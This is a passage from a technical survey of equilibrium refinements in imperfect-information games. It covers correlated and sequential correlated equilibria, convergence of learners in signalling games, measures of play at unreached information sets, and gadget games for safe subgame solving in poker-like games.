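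Even Aumann's correlated equilibrium can fail the condition. In one example, player 1 can stay out and get 3, or go to an event with player 2. If player 1 goes, player 1 chooses ordinary or better seats, and each player chooses event X or event Y. If they choose the same event, player 1 gets 1 at X or 2 at Y, plus 1 for better seats. If they choose different events, player 1 gets 0. The mediator tosses a coin to choose the event for both players, but tells player 1 to stay out and, if player 1 goes anyway, to take ordinary seats.

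Player 1 gets 3 by obeying and at most 2.5 on average by going, so this is a correlated equilibrium. But once player 1 has decided to go, following the remaining advice gives 1.5, while taking the better seats and then following the advice about the event gives 2.5. Play doesn't reach this point only because of player 1's own choice, so the mistake would show up in CFR's regrets.

The condition also corrected an error in the theory. CFR's local regrets correspond to counterfactual deviations, in which a player plays to reach one chosen information set, changes the action there and follows the recommendations everywhere else. The original version of the paper claimed that a player who cannot gain from any counterfactual deviation cannot gain by switching to a fixed strategy either. Revan MacQueen found a counterexample in which player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 1, or continue. If player 1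 continues, player 2 publicly chooses left or right, and player 1 then chooses a payoff of −2 or 2. The mediator tells player 1 to stop and, after either move by player 2, to choose −2. It tells player 2 to choose left half the time and right half the time.

A counterfactual deviation can correct only one of the two later choices. Continuing and correcting one gives 2 half the time and −2 half the time, an average of 0, which is worse than stopping. Continuing and correcting both gives 2. Observable sequential rationality rules out the mistake because it applies to each later information set separately, and at each one the better choice gains 4 with weight 1/2.

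The corrected follow-up paper extends this to a family of algorithms, extensive-form regret minimization. A user picks a set of deviations, each made up of separate changes at individual information sets, and the algorithm achieves observable sequential rationality for that set. Larger sets require more computation. Four of the sets that Morrill and colleagues identify are small enough to be practical in games of moderate length and still cover external, trigger and counterfactual deviations together. In benchmark games, larger sets typically led to better performance.

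Observable sequential rationality ignores information sets that the other players never lead to. Morrill and colleagues regard this as harmless for judging past play, because nobody experienced those situations. It matters for a program that will meet new opponents, and the foolish guess in Guess-the-Ace still satisfies observable sequential rationality.

### A mediator who forgives

Zhang's forgiving correlated equilibrium is stricter about a player's own deviations. The mediator keeps advising a player who has disobeyed, and the new advice must again be the best available. Zhang compares this to a navigation app that finds a new route after a wrong turn. The condition must hold for every record of recommendations the player may have received. Like observable sequential rationality, the condition covers only the information sets that can be reached when the other players follow their recommendations.

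Zhang's learning procedure splits regret over the whole game into local internal regrets, much as CFR does with external regret. Because the advice continues after a deviation, a version of the one-shot deviation principle applies. If no single change of action helps at any information set after any record of recommendations, no combination of changes helps either. The procedure therefore needs only local learners, and players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

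To cover the remaining information sets, Zhang (2023), in *No-regret Learning Dynamics for Sequential Correlated Equilibria*, applied the idea of Kreps and Wilson to the mediator. A signal h is a distribution over complete joint strategies, and it has full support if every joint strategy has positive probability. For such a signal, Bayes' rule gives a belief about what the mediator drew, given that a player has arrived at I with the record of recommendations m:

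β(s | I, m) = h(s) · O(s, I, m) / Σ_s′ h(s′) · O(s′, I, m)

O(s, I, m) is 1 if the draw s is compatible with arriving at I with the record m, and 0 otherwise. A sequential correlated equilibrium is a limit h* of full-support signals, together with the limit β* of their beliefs, such that for every I, m and deviation plan d

Σ_s β*(s | I, m) · [u(I, d, s) − u(I, s)] ≤ 0

where u(I, d, s) is the player's payoff from following d from I onwards while the others follow s, and u(I, s) is the payoff from following the recommendations.

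In Guess-the-Ace, the mediator cannot see the card either, so the belief assigns probability 1/52 to the ace, as in a sequential equilibrium. Any recommendation to guess "ace" therefore fails the test.

Taken literally, though, the condition is too strong, because it covers every record, including recommendations whose probability vanishes in the limit. Along the sequence the mediator must sometimes tell player 1 to make the offer, and player 1 would always do better to quit, so Guess-the-Ace would have no sequential correlated equilibrium. But Zhang's diagram places all sequential equilibria inside the new set. That is possible only if the condition is limited to recommendations that h* itself contains, including those for information sets that play never reaches. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) imposes a restriction of this kind when it perturbs a mediator's recommendations in games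 with simultaneous moves.

With that restriction, the concept is more permissive than sequential equilibrium, because the mediator's rare recommendations can be correlated. In the game with Out, L and R, the mediator can almost always recommend Out to player 1, and l or r to player 2 with equal probability. It recommends the pairs (L, l) and (R, r) with probability 1/n each, and (L, r) and (R, l) with probability 1/n² each. If player 2 has to move after hearing l, the belief in L is n/(n + 1), which tends to 1. After r, the belief in R likewise tends to 1. Each recommendation is therefore a best reply when player 2 hears it, and in the limit l is worth 1 and r is worth 0.9. In a sequential equilibrium player 2 has a single belief, and if l and r are both optimal, each is worth only about 0.47.

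These beliefs assume that player 1 was obeying a rare recommendation. If player 1 was told Out and chose L by mistake, the advice to player 2 contains no information about the mistake. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) instead lets the players make mistakes, as in Selten's perfect equilibrium.

### What the dynamics for sequential correlated equilibria guarantee

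Zhang's algorithm, S-CFR, combines the local internal-regret learners with the passage to the limit. Zhang observes that sequential correlated equilibria are limits of forgiving correlated equilibria with full support. If every joint strategy has positive probability, the other players' strategies lead to every information set with positive probability, so the forgiving condition applies everywhere. Zhang proves that S-CFR converges to the set of sequential correlated equilibria in every finite game with perfect recall, for any number of players and any payoffs.

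A mediator who never recommends a dominated action cannot have full support, so the rare actions have to come from forced mistakes, such as a floor ε on action probabilities. The definitions also require regret to vanish conditional on reaching each information set. As with the floors in CFR, the learners' remaining regret therefore has to become small compared with the reach probability of every information set before ε shrinks. Zhang's extended abstract gives no rate of convergence.

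Zhang lists sequential correlated equilibria as computable in polynomial time, unlike sequential equilibria, which are at least as hard to find as Nash equilibria. But the condition must hold separately for each record of recommendations, and the number of records can grow exponentially with the number of a player's moves. For example, a player with only 20 information sets who reaches the last one by choosing In 19 times may have received any of 524,288 records. Keeping a learner for each record therefore takes too much memory to be practical unless each player moves only a few times.

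### Signalling games

In a signalling game, a sender who knows a private type chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. It is the smallest kind of game in which learners must deal with beliefs that depend on their own play. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) study whether the latest strategies of gradient-based learners converge in these games.

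Proofs of such convergence usually rely on a global condition. The Minty condition, the weaker of the two standard ones, requires that from every strategy profile the directions in which payoffs improve point, on balance, towards the equilibrium q*. Formally, ⟨g(q), q − q*⟩ ≤ 0 for every profile q, where g(q) lists what each choice would gain at q.

Sahitaj and colleagues show that this can fail with two types, two signals and two actions. The types are equally likely. The sender earns 1.5 for the signal that matches the type and another 1 if the receiver's action matches the type. The receiver earns 1 for a matching action. Honesty is dominant for the sender, so the only equilibrium is honest signals and trusting replies. In the profile where both types lie and the receiver reverses every signal, each type earns 1 but would earn 1.5 by being honest, so each type contributes −0.5 to the inner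 product. Because both types lie, reversing each signal earns the receiver 1 more than trusting it would, so each signal contributes 1. The inner product is −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the condition fails.

A local result still holds. An equilibrium is strict if each type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best action after every signal. It is variationally stable if the inner product is strictly negative at every other point close to it. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that, when every signal is used, an equilibrium is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. Since their games have as many signals as types, such an equilibrium must be separating, with a different signal for each type. Earlier theorems then imply that mirror descent and a related method converge to it from nearby starting points.

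If a type is indifferent between two signals, shifting probability from one to the other changes the profile but leaves the inner product at zero, so the equilibrium cannot be stable. For the converse, the proof gives a radius around the equilibrium that depends on how much worse the second-best choices are and how quickly payoffs and beliefs change. In the honest-signal game the radius is 1/8, measured as the sum of all absolute differences in probabilities. If both types and the receiver at both signals err equally often, the profile stays within this radius when the error rate is below 1/64, or about 1.6%.

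Suppose every type prefers its honest signal to any other, whatever the receiver does after either, and the receiver has a unique best action after an honest signal. Then the only EFCCE is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium with honest signals, and learners who minimize the corresponding regret reach it on average from any starting point. A type that sometimes sent another signal would gain by always sending the honest one, even without seeing the recommendation. Every signal therefore occurs and reveals the type, which determines the receiver's reply and removes the problem of unreached positions. The assumption is much stronger than ordinary dominance. In the coordination game above, costly Left survived because it sometimes earned 0.9 while plain Left sometimes earned 0.

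The experiments compared projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent, an optimistic version of mirror ascent and PPO on seven small games. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended within 0.01 of a target equilibrium.

| Target equilibria | Start | Gradient | Mirror | Optimistic mirror | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling | random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
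| Pooling and separating | random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating | random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | random | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| Several pooling | near a target | 56% | 52% | 48% | 88% |
| One mixed | either | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal. The game with a mixed equilibrium is a reputation game based on one by Kreps and Wilson. The sender is "sane" with probability 0.6 and otherwise always fights its rival. The rival, who is the receiver, wants to stay in the market only if the sender is sane. In equilibrium the sane sender fights with probability 2/3, and after a fight the rival stays with probability 2/3. Fighting gives a sane sender a higher payoff when the rival leaves more often, and staying gives the rival a higher payoff when sane senders fight more often. Under three of the four methods,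 the strategies kept changing for the whole run. The fourth, optimistic mirror ascent, settled after a median of 70 steps from random starts.

With four types, four signals and four actions, again only optimistic mirror ascent reached the mixed equilibrium. From nearby starts it needed a median of almost 10,000 steps, and from random starts 18% of the runs failed. All four methods still reached the strict equilibrium in every run.

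### Pooling and the signal that nobody sends

The theorem does not cover pooling equilibria, because they leave some signal unused and Bayes' rule gives no belief after that signal. Sahitaj and colleagues use a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that allows any belief there, though the receiver's reply must still be a best reply to some belief. In a signalling game this version is no weaker than sequential equilibrium, since each type can tremble towards an unused signal at its own rate and any belief can arise in the limit.

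The experiments do not check even that, because their measure of distance to a pooling equilibrium leaves out the receiver's reply to the unused signal. Convergence to a pooling equilibrium therefore means only that the senders have pooled and the receiver answers the common signal correctly.

The receiver's reply to a signal that is not sent in equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm. In the benchmark with one pooling equilibrium, signal A gives the sender a payoff of 2 and signal B gives 0.5, whatever the receiver does. The sender has two types, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the receiver tries to guess the type. Mirror ascent multiplies both types' odds of sending B by the same factor in every step, so the receiver's belief after B depends on the starting strategies. If the two types start with equal odds, the belief in the likelier type tends to 0.6 and the receiver learns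 to guess that type. If the rarer type starts with twice the odds of the other, the belief in the rarer type tends to 0.57 and the receiver learns to guess the rarer type. The starting strategies therefore determine the reply to B, as the prior did in fictitious play.

Projected gradient ascent brings the probability of B to exactly zero within a few steps. From then on, the experiments use the original type probabilities as the belief, so the receiver always learns to guess the more likely type. Each guess is part of a sequential equilibrium, and both count as the same result in the score.

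Leaving out mixed equilibria also affects the scores in the game with several pooling equilibria. There the sender earns 1 if the receiver guesses the likelier type, whichever signal the sender uses. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that the failed runs became trapped at points that are not equilibria. Another possible explanation is that these runs reached mixed equilibria, which the score does not count. Once the receiver guesses the likelier type after both signals, the sender earns 1 either way and has no reason to stop using the second signal. For runs of the first three methods that started near a target, the average final distance was about 0.02, just outside the tolerance of 0.01.

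In these experiments, the gradient and mirror learners use payoffs given arrival, so the receiver learns at full speed even after a signal that is rarely sent. Dynamics that only lead to an EFCCE may leave the receiver with a bad response to such a signal. Suppose both types get 1 from the usual signal, and from a new signal they get 2 if the receiver accepts and 0 if the receiver refuses. After the new signal, accepting gives the receiver 1 with either type and refusing gives 0. An EFCCE can have both types send the usual signal because the receiver plans to refuse the new one. No belief justifies that refusal, so the outcome is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It can still be an EFCCE because the EFCCE condition restricts the receiver's response only to signals that somebody sends.

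## Measuring play at unreached positions, and what better play there gains

The signalling experiments did not score the receiver's reply to an unused signal. Experiments on poker and similar games often do the same by reporting only exploitability. Other measures cover unreached positions, but each needs an extra input, such as beliefs or a model of how opponents err.

### Why exploitability can stay at zero

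To compute player 2's exploitability, a program finds player 1's best reply from the start of the game. Player 2's plan at an information set I matters only if this best reply leads there. Suppose player 1 can head for I with a single move, and that this move costs player 1 an amount c if player 2 replies well. If player 2 instead replies badly, wasting w on each arrival, and plays optimally elsewhere, exploitability is

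max(0, w − c)

Exploitability therefore stays at zero as long as player 2 gives back no more than player 1 lost by the mistake. In a small game from Farina and Sandholm, player 1 either takes 1 at once or moves on, and player 2 then chooses whether player 1 gets 0 or −5. If player 2 would choose −5, moving on is 6 worse for player 1 than taking 1. Choosing 0 gives back only 5 of that, so exploitability is still zero. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1's mistake loses $980.77 against the best reply, and player 2 gives back $961.54 by guessing the ace.

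### Regret given arrival

The most direct alternative is the largest conditional regret at any information set, which Kroer and colleagues computed in their Leduc experiments with beliefs from Bayes' rule. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a local version that takes less computation and considers changing one action at a time. This version divides the counterfactual regret at I by r₋ᵢ(I), the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. CFR already computes both numbers.

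If a player makes at most k moves in a game and their local regret is at most δ at every position, they cannot gain more than kδ by changing their whole strategy. Small regret everywhere therefore implies low exploitability, but a strategy with low exploitability can still have large regret at some positions.

The division is undefined if r₋ᵢ(I) is zero. For strategies learned without a minimum action probability, Ren and colleagues set one of 10⁻¹⁵, which in effect assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. In the game with Out, L and R, player 2's belief in L is then 1/2, so l is worth 0.5 and r is worth 0.45. The measure therefore gives r a regret of 0.05, even though r is part of a sequential equilibrium in which player 2 believes R is the more likely mistake.

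Small probabilities left over from early learning can distort the score more. Suppose player 1 almost always plays Out, R is still twice as likely as L, and player 2 always chooses l. The belief in L is then 1/3, so l is worth 0.33, r is worth 0.6, and the regret is 0.27. Yet the strategies can be arbitrarily close to those of the sequential equilibrium in which player 2 chooses l because L is the more likely mistake.

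Konicki and colleagues make beliefs part of the solution, so they don't rely on such leftovers. They also give procedures that check an assessment for sequential rationality, Bayes' rule and AGM-consistency. But the check is only as strict as its condition on beliefs, so guessing the ace can still pass it.

Even with sensible beliefs, a strategy with zero regret can be predictable. In *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý discuss a version of matching pennies in which player 2 hides a penny and player 1 wins 1 by guessing which side is up. Before the guess, player 2 can also give player 1 a gift of 1, which is a mistake. If player 2 is equally likely to make this mistake with either side up, both guesses have zero regret after a gift. But if player 1 always guesses heads after a gift, player 1 gets a total of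 only 1 when the penny shows tails, while guessing 50/50 averages 1.5 whichever side is up.

Bernasconi and colleagues reported average regret, which can hide a severe fault at a single information set. In five-rank Leduc, even the largest possible regret at one information set raises a player's average by only 0.06 chips. The maximum regret across information sets has the opposite drawback, because a single information set that opponents reach only after several mistakes can determine it.

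### Erring opponents and known solutions

Another option is to measure payoff against opponents who make mistakes. This needs no separate beliefs, because the opponent's error rates determine how likely each position is. Against an opponent who makes the offer in one game out of a hundred, guessing the ace costs player 2 about $9.62 per game. But the ranking of strategies can depend on the choice of opponent. In the game with Out, L and R, l does better against opponents whose mistakes are mostly L, and r against those whose mistakes are mostly R.

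One can also measure the distance between the learned strategies and a known refined equilibrium, as Bernasconi and colleagues did in their three-by-three game. The exact algorithm of Farina and colleagues can compute such an equilibrium in games of moderate size. The distance is easy to interpret only if the refined equilibrium is unique. Otherwise a program may be far from the chosen equilibrium because it has found a different, equally good one.

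For the profile in which player 1 quits and player 2 guesses the ace, the measures give:

| Measure | What it needs | Score in Guess-the-Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | nothing beyond the game | $0 |
| Largest conditional regret | a belief at every information set | $961.54 |
| Average conditional regret | a belief at every information set | $480.77 |
| Loss against an opponent who offers 1% of the time | a model of the opponent's mistakes | $9.62 |
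| Distance to the sequential equilibrium | the solution itself | 1, the largest possible difference in a probability |

Regret and distance from equilibrium can disagree because play with low regret can be far from every exact equilibrium. If a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.999, always taking 0.999 is a 0.001-Nash equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium never takes it. Conversely, if every action probability is close to its value in an equilibrium, no player can gain much in the whole game, so ordinary regret is low. Conditional regret can still be high, because tiny changes in the probabilities of unlikely actions can change beliefs completely, as the leftover probabilities of L and R show.

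### Using regret to control the floor

Ren and colleagues use the largest local regret during learning as well as afterwards. When every action has a minimum probability, it is difficult to choose how fast to reduce that minimum. Their algorithm is a form of CFR that runs in phases and, within each phase, penalizes distance from a reference strategy. At the start of each phase, it checks whether the largest local regret is below a threshold and, if so, reduces both the minimum probability and the threshold by the same factor.

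In five-rank Leduc, the floor starts at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.5. Each reduction halves both, so seven reductions bring the floor below 0.001. Because the regret caused by forced mistakes is roughly proportional to the floor, a threshold that the program can reach at the start stays reachable as both shrink.

In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc, Goofspiel and liar's dice, large and small fixed floors had the same drawbacks as in the earlier Leduc experiments. With a floor of 0.001, regret did not improve in three-card Goofspiel. The shrinking floor reduced both exploitability and the largest regret, which fell below 10⁻¹⁰ in liar's dice with six-sided dice. Ren and colleagues tuned the starting floor, threshold and factor separately for each game. Their convergence proof assumes that every phase runs forever, so it does not cover the tests, whose phases lasted 1 to 200 rounds.

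### What refinement gains against imperfect opponents

Čermák and colleagues compared the payoffs that several refinements earn against different opponents. These opponents were unfinished strategies from CFR and from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves by simulating games, and a model of human players in which mistakes that lose more payoff are less common.

For each opponent they also calculated the highest and lowest payoffs that any Nash equilibrium strategy could get. A linear program can find these limits by maximizing or minimizing the payoff against that opponent over all strategies that secure the value of the game.

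The gap between the best and worst Nash strategies was large. The refinements usually came close to the best and differed very little from one another. This is good evidence that using some refinement is worthwhile and that the choice of refinement matters little in such games. It is weaker evidence about the gain over an ordinary solver, because a solver may by luck return something better than the worst Nash strategy.

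Even the simplest refinement, which only rules out weakly dominated strategies, did well. Farina warns that this isn't enough in general. Suppose that in Guess-the-Ace player 1 can still hand over the $1,000 after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace is then no longer dominated, since player 1 might hand over the money only after that guess. But the program that Čermák and colleagues used picks the Nash strategy that does best against a uniformly random opponent. Such an opponent makes every mistake with some probability and is equally likely to hand over the money after either wrong guess, so the program still chooses "not the ace". The refinement's good results may therefore owe more to how the program selects a strategy than to the refinement's definition.

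Farina and Sandholm also found that strategies from a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which only the opponent trembles, tend to earn more than ordinary Nash strategies against imperfect opponents.

### The case of a perfect opponent

All these gains come from opponents' mistakes. In a fully solved two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game against an opponent who never errs, so refinement gains nothing. A developer who expects only very strong opponents could reasonably ignore refinement.

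This argument depends on solving the whole game in advance, which is impossible for the largest games. Programs for such games usually start from a blueprint strategy and then, at some point during play, solve the rest of the game in more detail, which is called subgame solving. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, credit subgame solving with making the central difference in superhuman play of no-limit Texas hold'em and Fog of War chess. They show that refinement can matter in subgame solving even against a perfect opponent.

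### Subgames and gadget games

With hidden information, a subgame has to include every position that fits what is publicly known. In poker, these are all the possible deals of private cards after the same bets. To solve the subgame, a program needs the probability of each position, which depends on how the opponent has played so far.

The simplest approach assumes the opponent followed the blueprint. This often works well, but researchers call it unsafe because it has the same risk as fixed beliefs in test-time training.

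Gadget games avoid the assumption by giving the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame. In the resolving gadget, as in test-time training, the opponent chooses between entering the subgame and stopping for a fixed payoff. It makes this choice at each of its information sets there, and the payoff is what it could get from that set against the blueprint. The payoff comes from a counterfactual best response, which, as *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) explains, plays as well as possible even at information sets that its own earlier actions avoid. If the opponent gains nothing by entering against the player's new strategy, it does no better at any of these sets than against the blueprint, so exploitability cannot rise.

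In the max-margin gadget, the opponent must enter the subgame but chooses which of its information sets to enter at. The player's payoff is the improvement over the blueprint, so the player maximizes the smallest improvement across those information sets.

Let V(s) be the player's payoff at the opponent's information set s if the opponent replies as well as possible from there, and let r(s) be the probability that an opponent who plays a best response to the new strategy arrives at s. Kubíček and colleagues prove that if V does not fall at any s, exploitability falls by at least

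Σ_s r(s) · [V_new(s) − V_blueprint(s)]

The resolving gadget does not reward the player for these improvements. Once V_new is at least V_blueprint at every s, the opponent always stops, and the player gets the same payoff however much better the new strategy is. The subgame is then unreached in the gadget game, although play has already reached it in the real game.

### A forfeit that survives

Kubíček and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, winning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or forfeits and loses 1. Forfeiting is strictly dominated, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads and tails equally often, which gives player 1 an average of 0.5.

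Suppose player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time. It earns 0 on average if player 2 chose heads and −0.5 if player 2 chose tails. In the resolving gadget, player 2 can stop, which gives player 1 those average payoffs, so any strategy that earns at least 0 against heads and at least −0.5 against tails is an equilibrium strategy for player 1. The table lists four of these strategies and their exploitability in the original game.

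| Player 1's forfeit / heads / tails | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (the blueprint) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A solver could return the blueprint unchanged, including its dominated forfeit. Player 1 then loses money against a perfect opponent, because player 1 has to act in every real game. These strategies are equally good in the gadget game only because player 2 can stop, which the original game doesn't allow.

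The max-margin gadget has only one equilibrium strategy for player 1, the third row. This strategy is much better than the blueprint but worse than the best solution of the resolving gadget. The blueprint did worse against tails, which leaves more room for improvement there, so player 1 has to favor heads to equalize the two improvements. Kubíček and colleagues show that the max-margin gadget can exclude every equilibrium strategy of the original game, even in an endgame where the program can calculate all payoffs exactly. Researchers had widely believed that this gadget was strictly superior.

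### Gadget game sequential equilibrium

Their remedy forces the opponent to enter with at least a small probability. At each choice the gadget adds, every action a must have probability greater than ε · p(a), where p is a fixed prior with positive probabilities. A gadget game sequential equilibrium (GGSE) is a Nash equilibrium of the gadget game obtained as ε goes to zero.

Only the opponent trembles, and at most once on any path. This keeps the computation stable because it avoids the repeated multiplication by ε that a minimum probability on every action would require. It also makes the concept weaker than sequential equilibrium, since information sets reached only after a further mistake inside the subgame may still have bad plans. Kubíček and colleagues accept this because the gadget game and the original game differ only in the added choices.

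The beliefs come from the prior. In matching pennies, if player 2 must enter equally often after heads and after tails, forfeiting loses 1 and either guess wins 0.5 on average, so player 1 never forfeits. Both guesses are equally good, however, so the last three rows of the table are all GGSEs. If the prior gives heads more weight, player 1 must always guess heads, which has exploitability 0.5. The refinement removes forfeiting, the dominated action, but does not by itself make player 1 unpredictable.

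Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of the gadget game, some GGSE is at least as good for the player at each of the opponent's information sets where the subgame starts. Restricting the search to GGSEs therefore doesn't rule out the best solutions. But the theorem doesn't imply that the GGSE for a particular prior beats the solution an ordinary solver would find.

They recommend taking the prior from the opponent's blueprint, weighting each entry by how often the blueprint leads there. This uses the same information as unsafe solving but keeps the safety guarantee. If the opponent willingly enters some parts of the subgame in equilibrium, those entries outweigh the vanishing prior, and the player's beliefs no longer follow the prior at information sets that both can reach. This always happens in the max-margin gadget, because the opponent must enter somewhere.

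### Changing CFR and linear programming

To find a GGSE with CFR, Kubíček and colleagues change only the opponent's added choices. There the program uses the matrix method for floors to mix the strategy that regret matching proposes with the prior:

new strategy = (1 − ε) · proposed strategy + ε · prior

It transforms the regrets at those choices to match. Everything inside the subgame stays the same, so a round takes hardly any longer. The linear program needs only a small extra term in its objective, as for the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium.

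CFR needs more rounds. The main experiments ran 5,000 rounds with ε = 0.001, so if the opponent enters a position only when forced, the entry probabilities add up to at most 5 over the whole run, and to only 0.005 where the prior is at its minimum of 0.001. CFR's bound on regret given arrival therefore guarantees very little at such positions, though regret matching can still learn from tiny regrets, as in Guess-the-Ace.

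### Experiments on subgame solving

Kubíček and colleagues ran their tests on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em, and liar's dice with one four-sided die per player. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and made 20 more by drawing the action probabilities at each information set at random. They solved all the subgames at a fixed depth, which in Leduc meant after the public card, and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy in the whole game. Exploitability is an adequate measure here because opponents reach these subgames in the original game.

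The experiments compared both gadgets with no prior, a uniform prior and the blueprint prior. Adding a prior did not raise exploitability and often lowered it, in the best cases by more than half. The gains were larger for the resolving gadget. Without a prior, max-margin solutions were often better than resolving ones, as earlier researchers had found. With a prior, resolving solutions were better in Leduc. Solving the subgames with linear programming gave similar results.

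Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor but did comparatively worse as the blueprint improved. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did about as well as unsafe solving on poor blueprints and kept its guarantee on good ones. Runs with a prior converged more slowly, but even after few rounds they were no worse than runs without one.

The improvement was small in some cases, and in others no refinement can help. Kubíček and colleagues give an example from rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. The guarantee protects the player's payoff separately at each of the opponent's information sets, including the one after scissors, even though no sensible opponent would choose scissors against this blueprint. Rock wins 1 against scissors, so the new strategy must also win 1 against scissors, and only rock does. Both gadgets therefore return the blueprint, which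 always loses to paper.

A second experiment tested the usual approach for large games, in which the program looks a few moves ahead and then relies on a learned value function. Kubíček and colleagues played the methods against each other in seven-card Goofspiel and in liar's dice with two dice each, and recorded each method's lowest win rate against any opponent. Unsafe solving did well and max-margin badly in Goofspiel, while the reverse was true in liar's dice. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did well in both. This is a much weaker test than exploitability, since even the most successful of a few opponents may be far from a best response. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet tried the refinement in full Texas hold'em or Fog of War chess.

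The test-time training of Kubicek and colleagues could also work less well when the opponent prefers to stop, because it scales the training signal for the subgame by the probability that the opponent enters. As the player's strategy improves, the opponent enters less often and the signal weakens. A minimum entry probability would keep the signal from vanishing.
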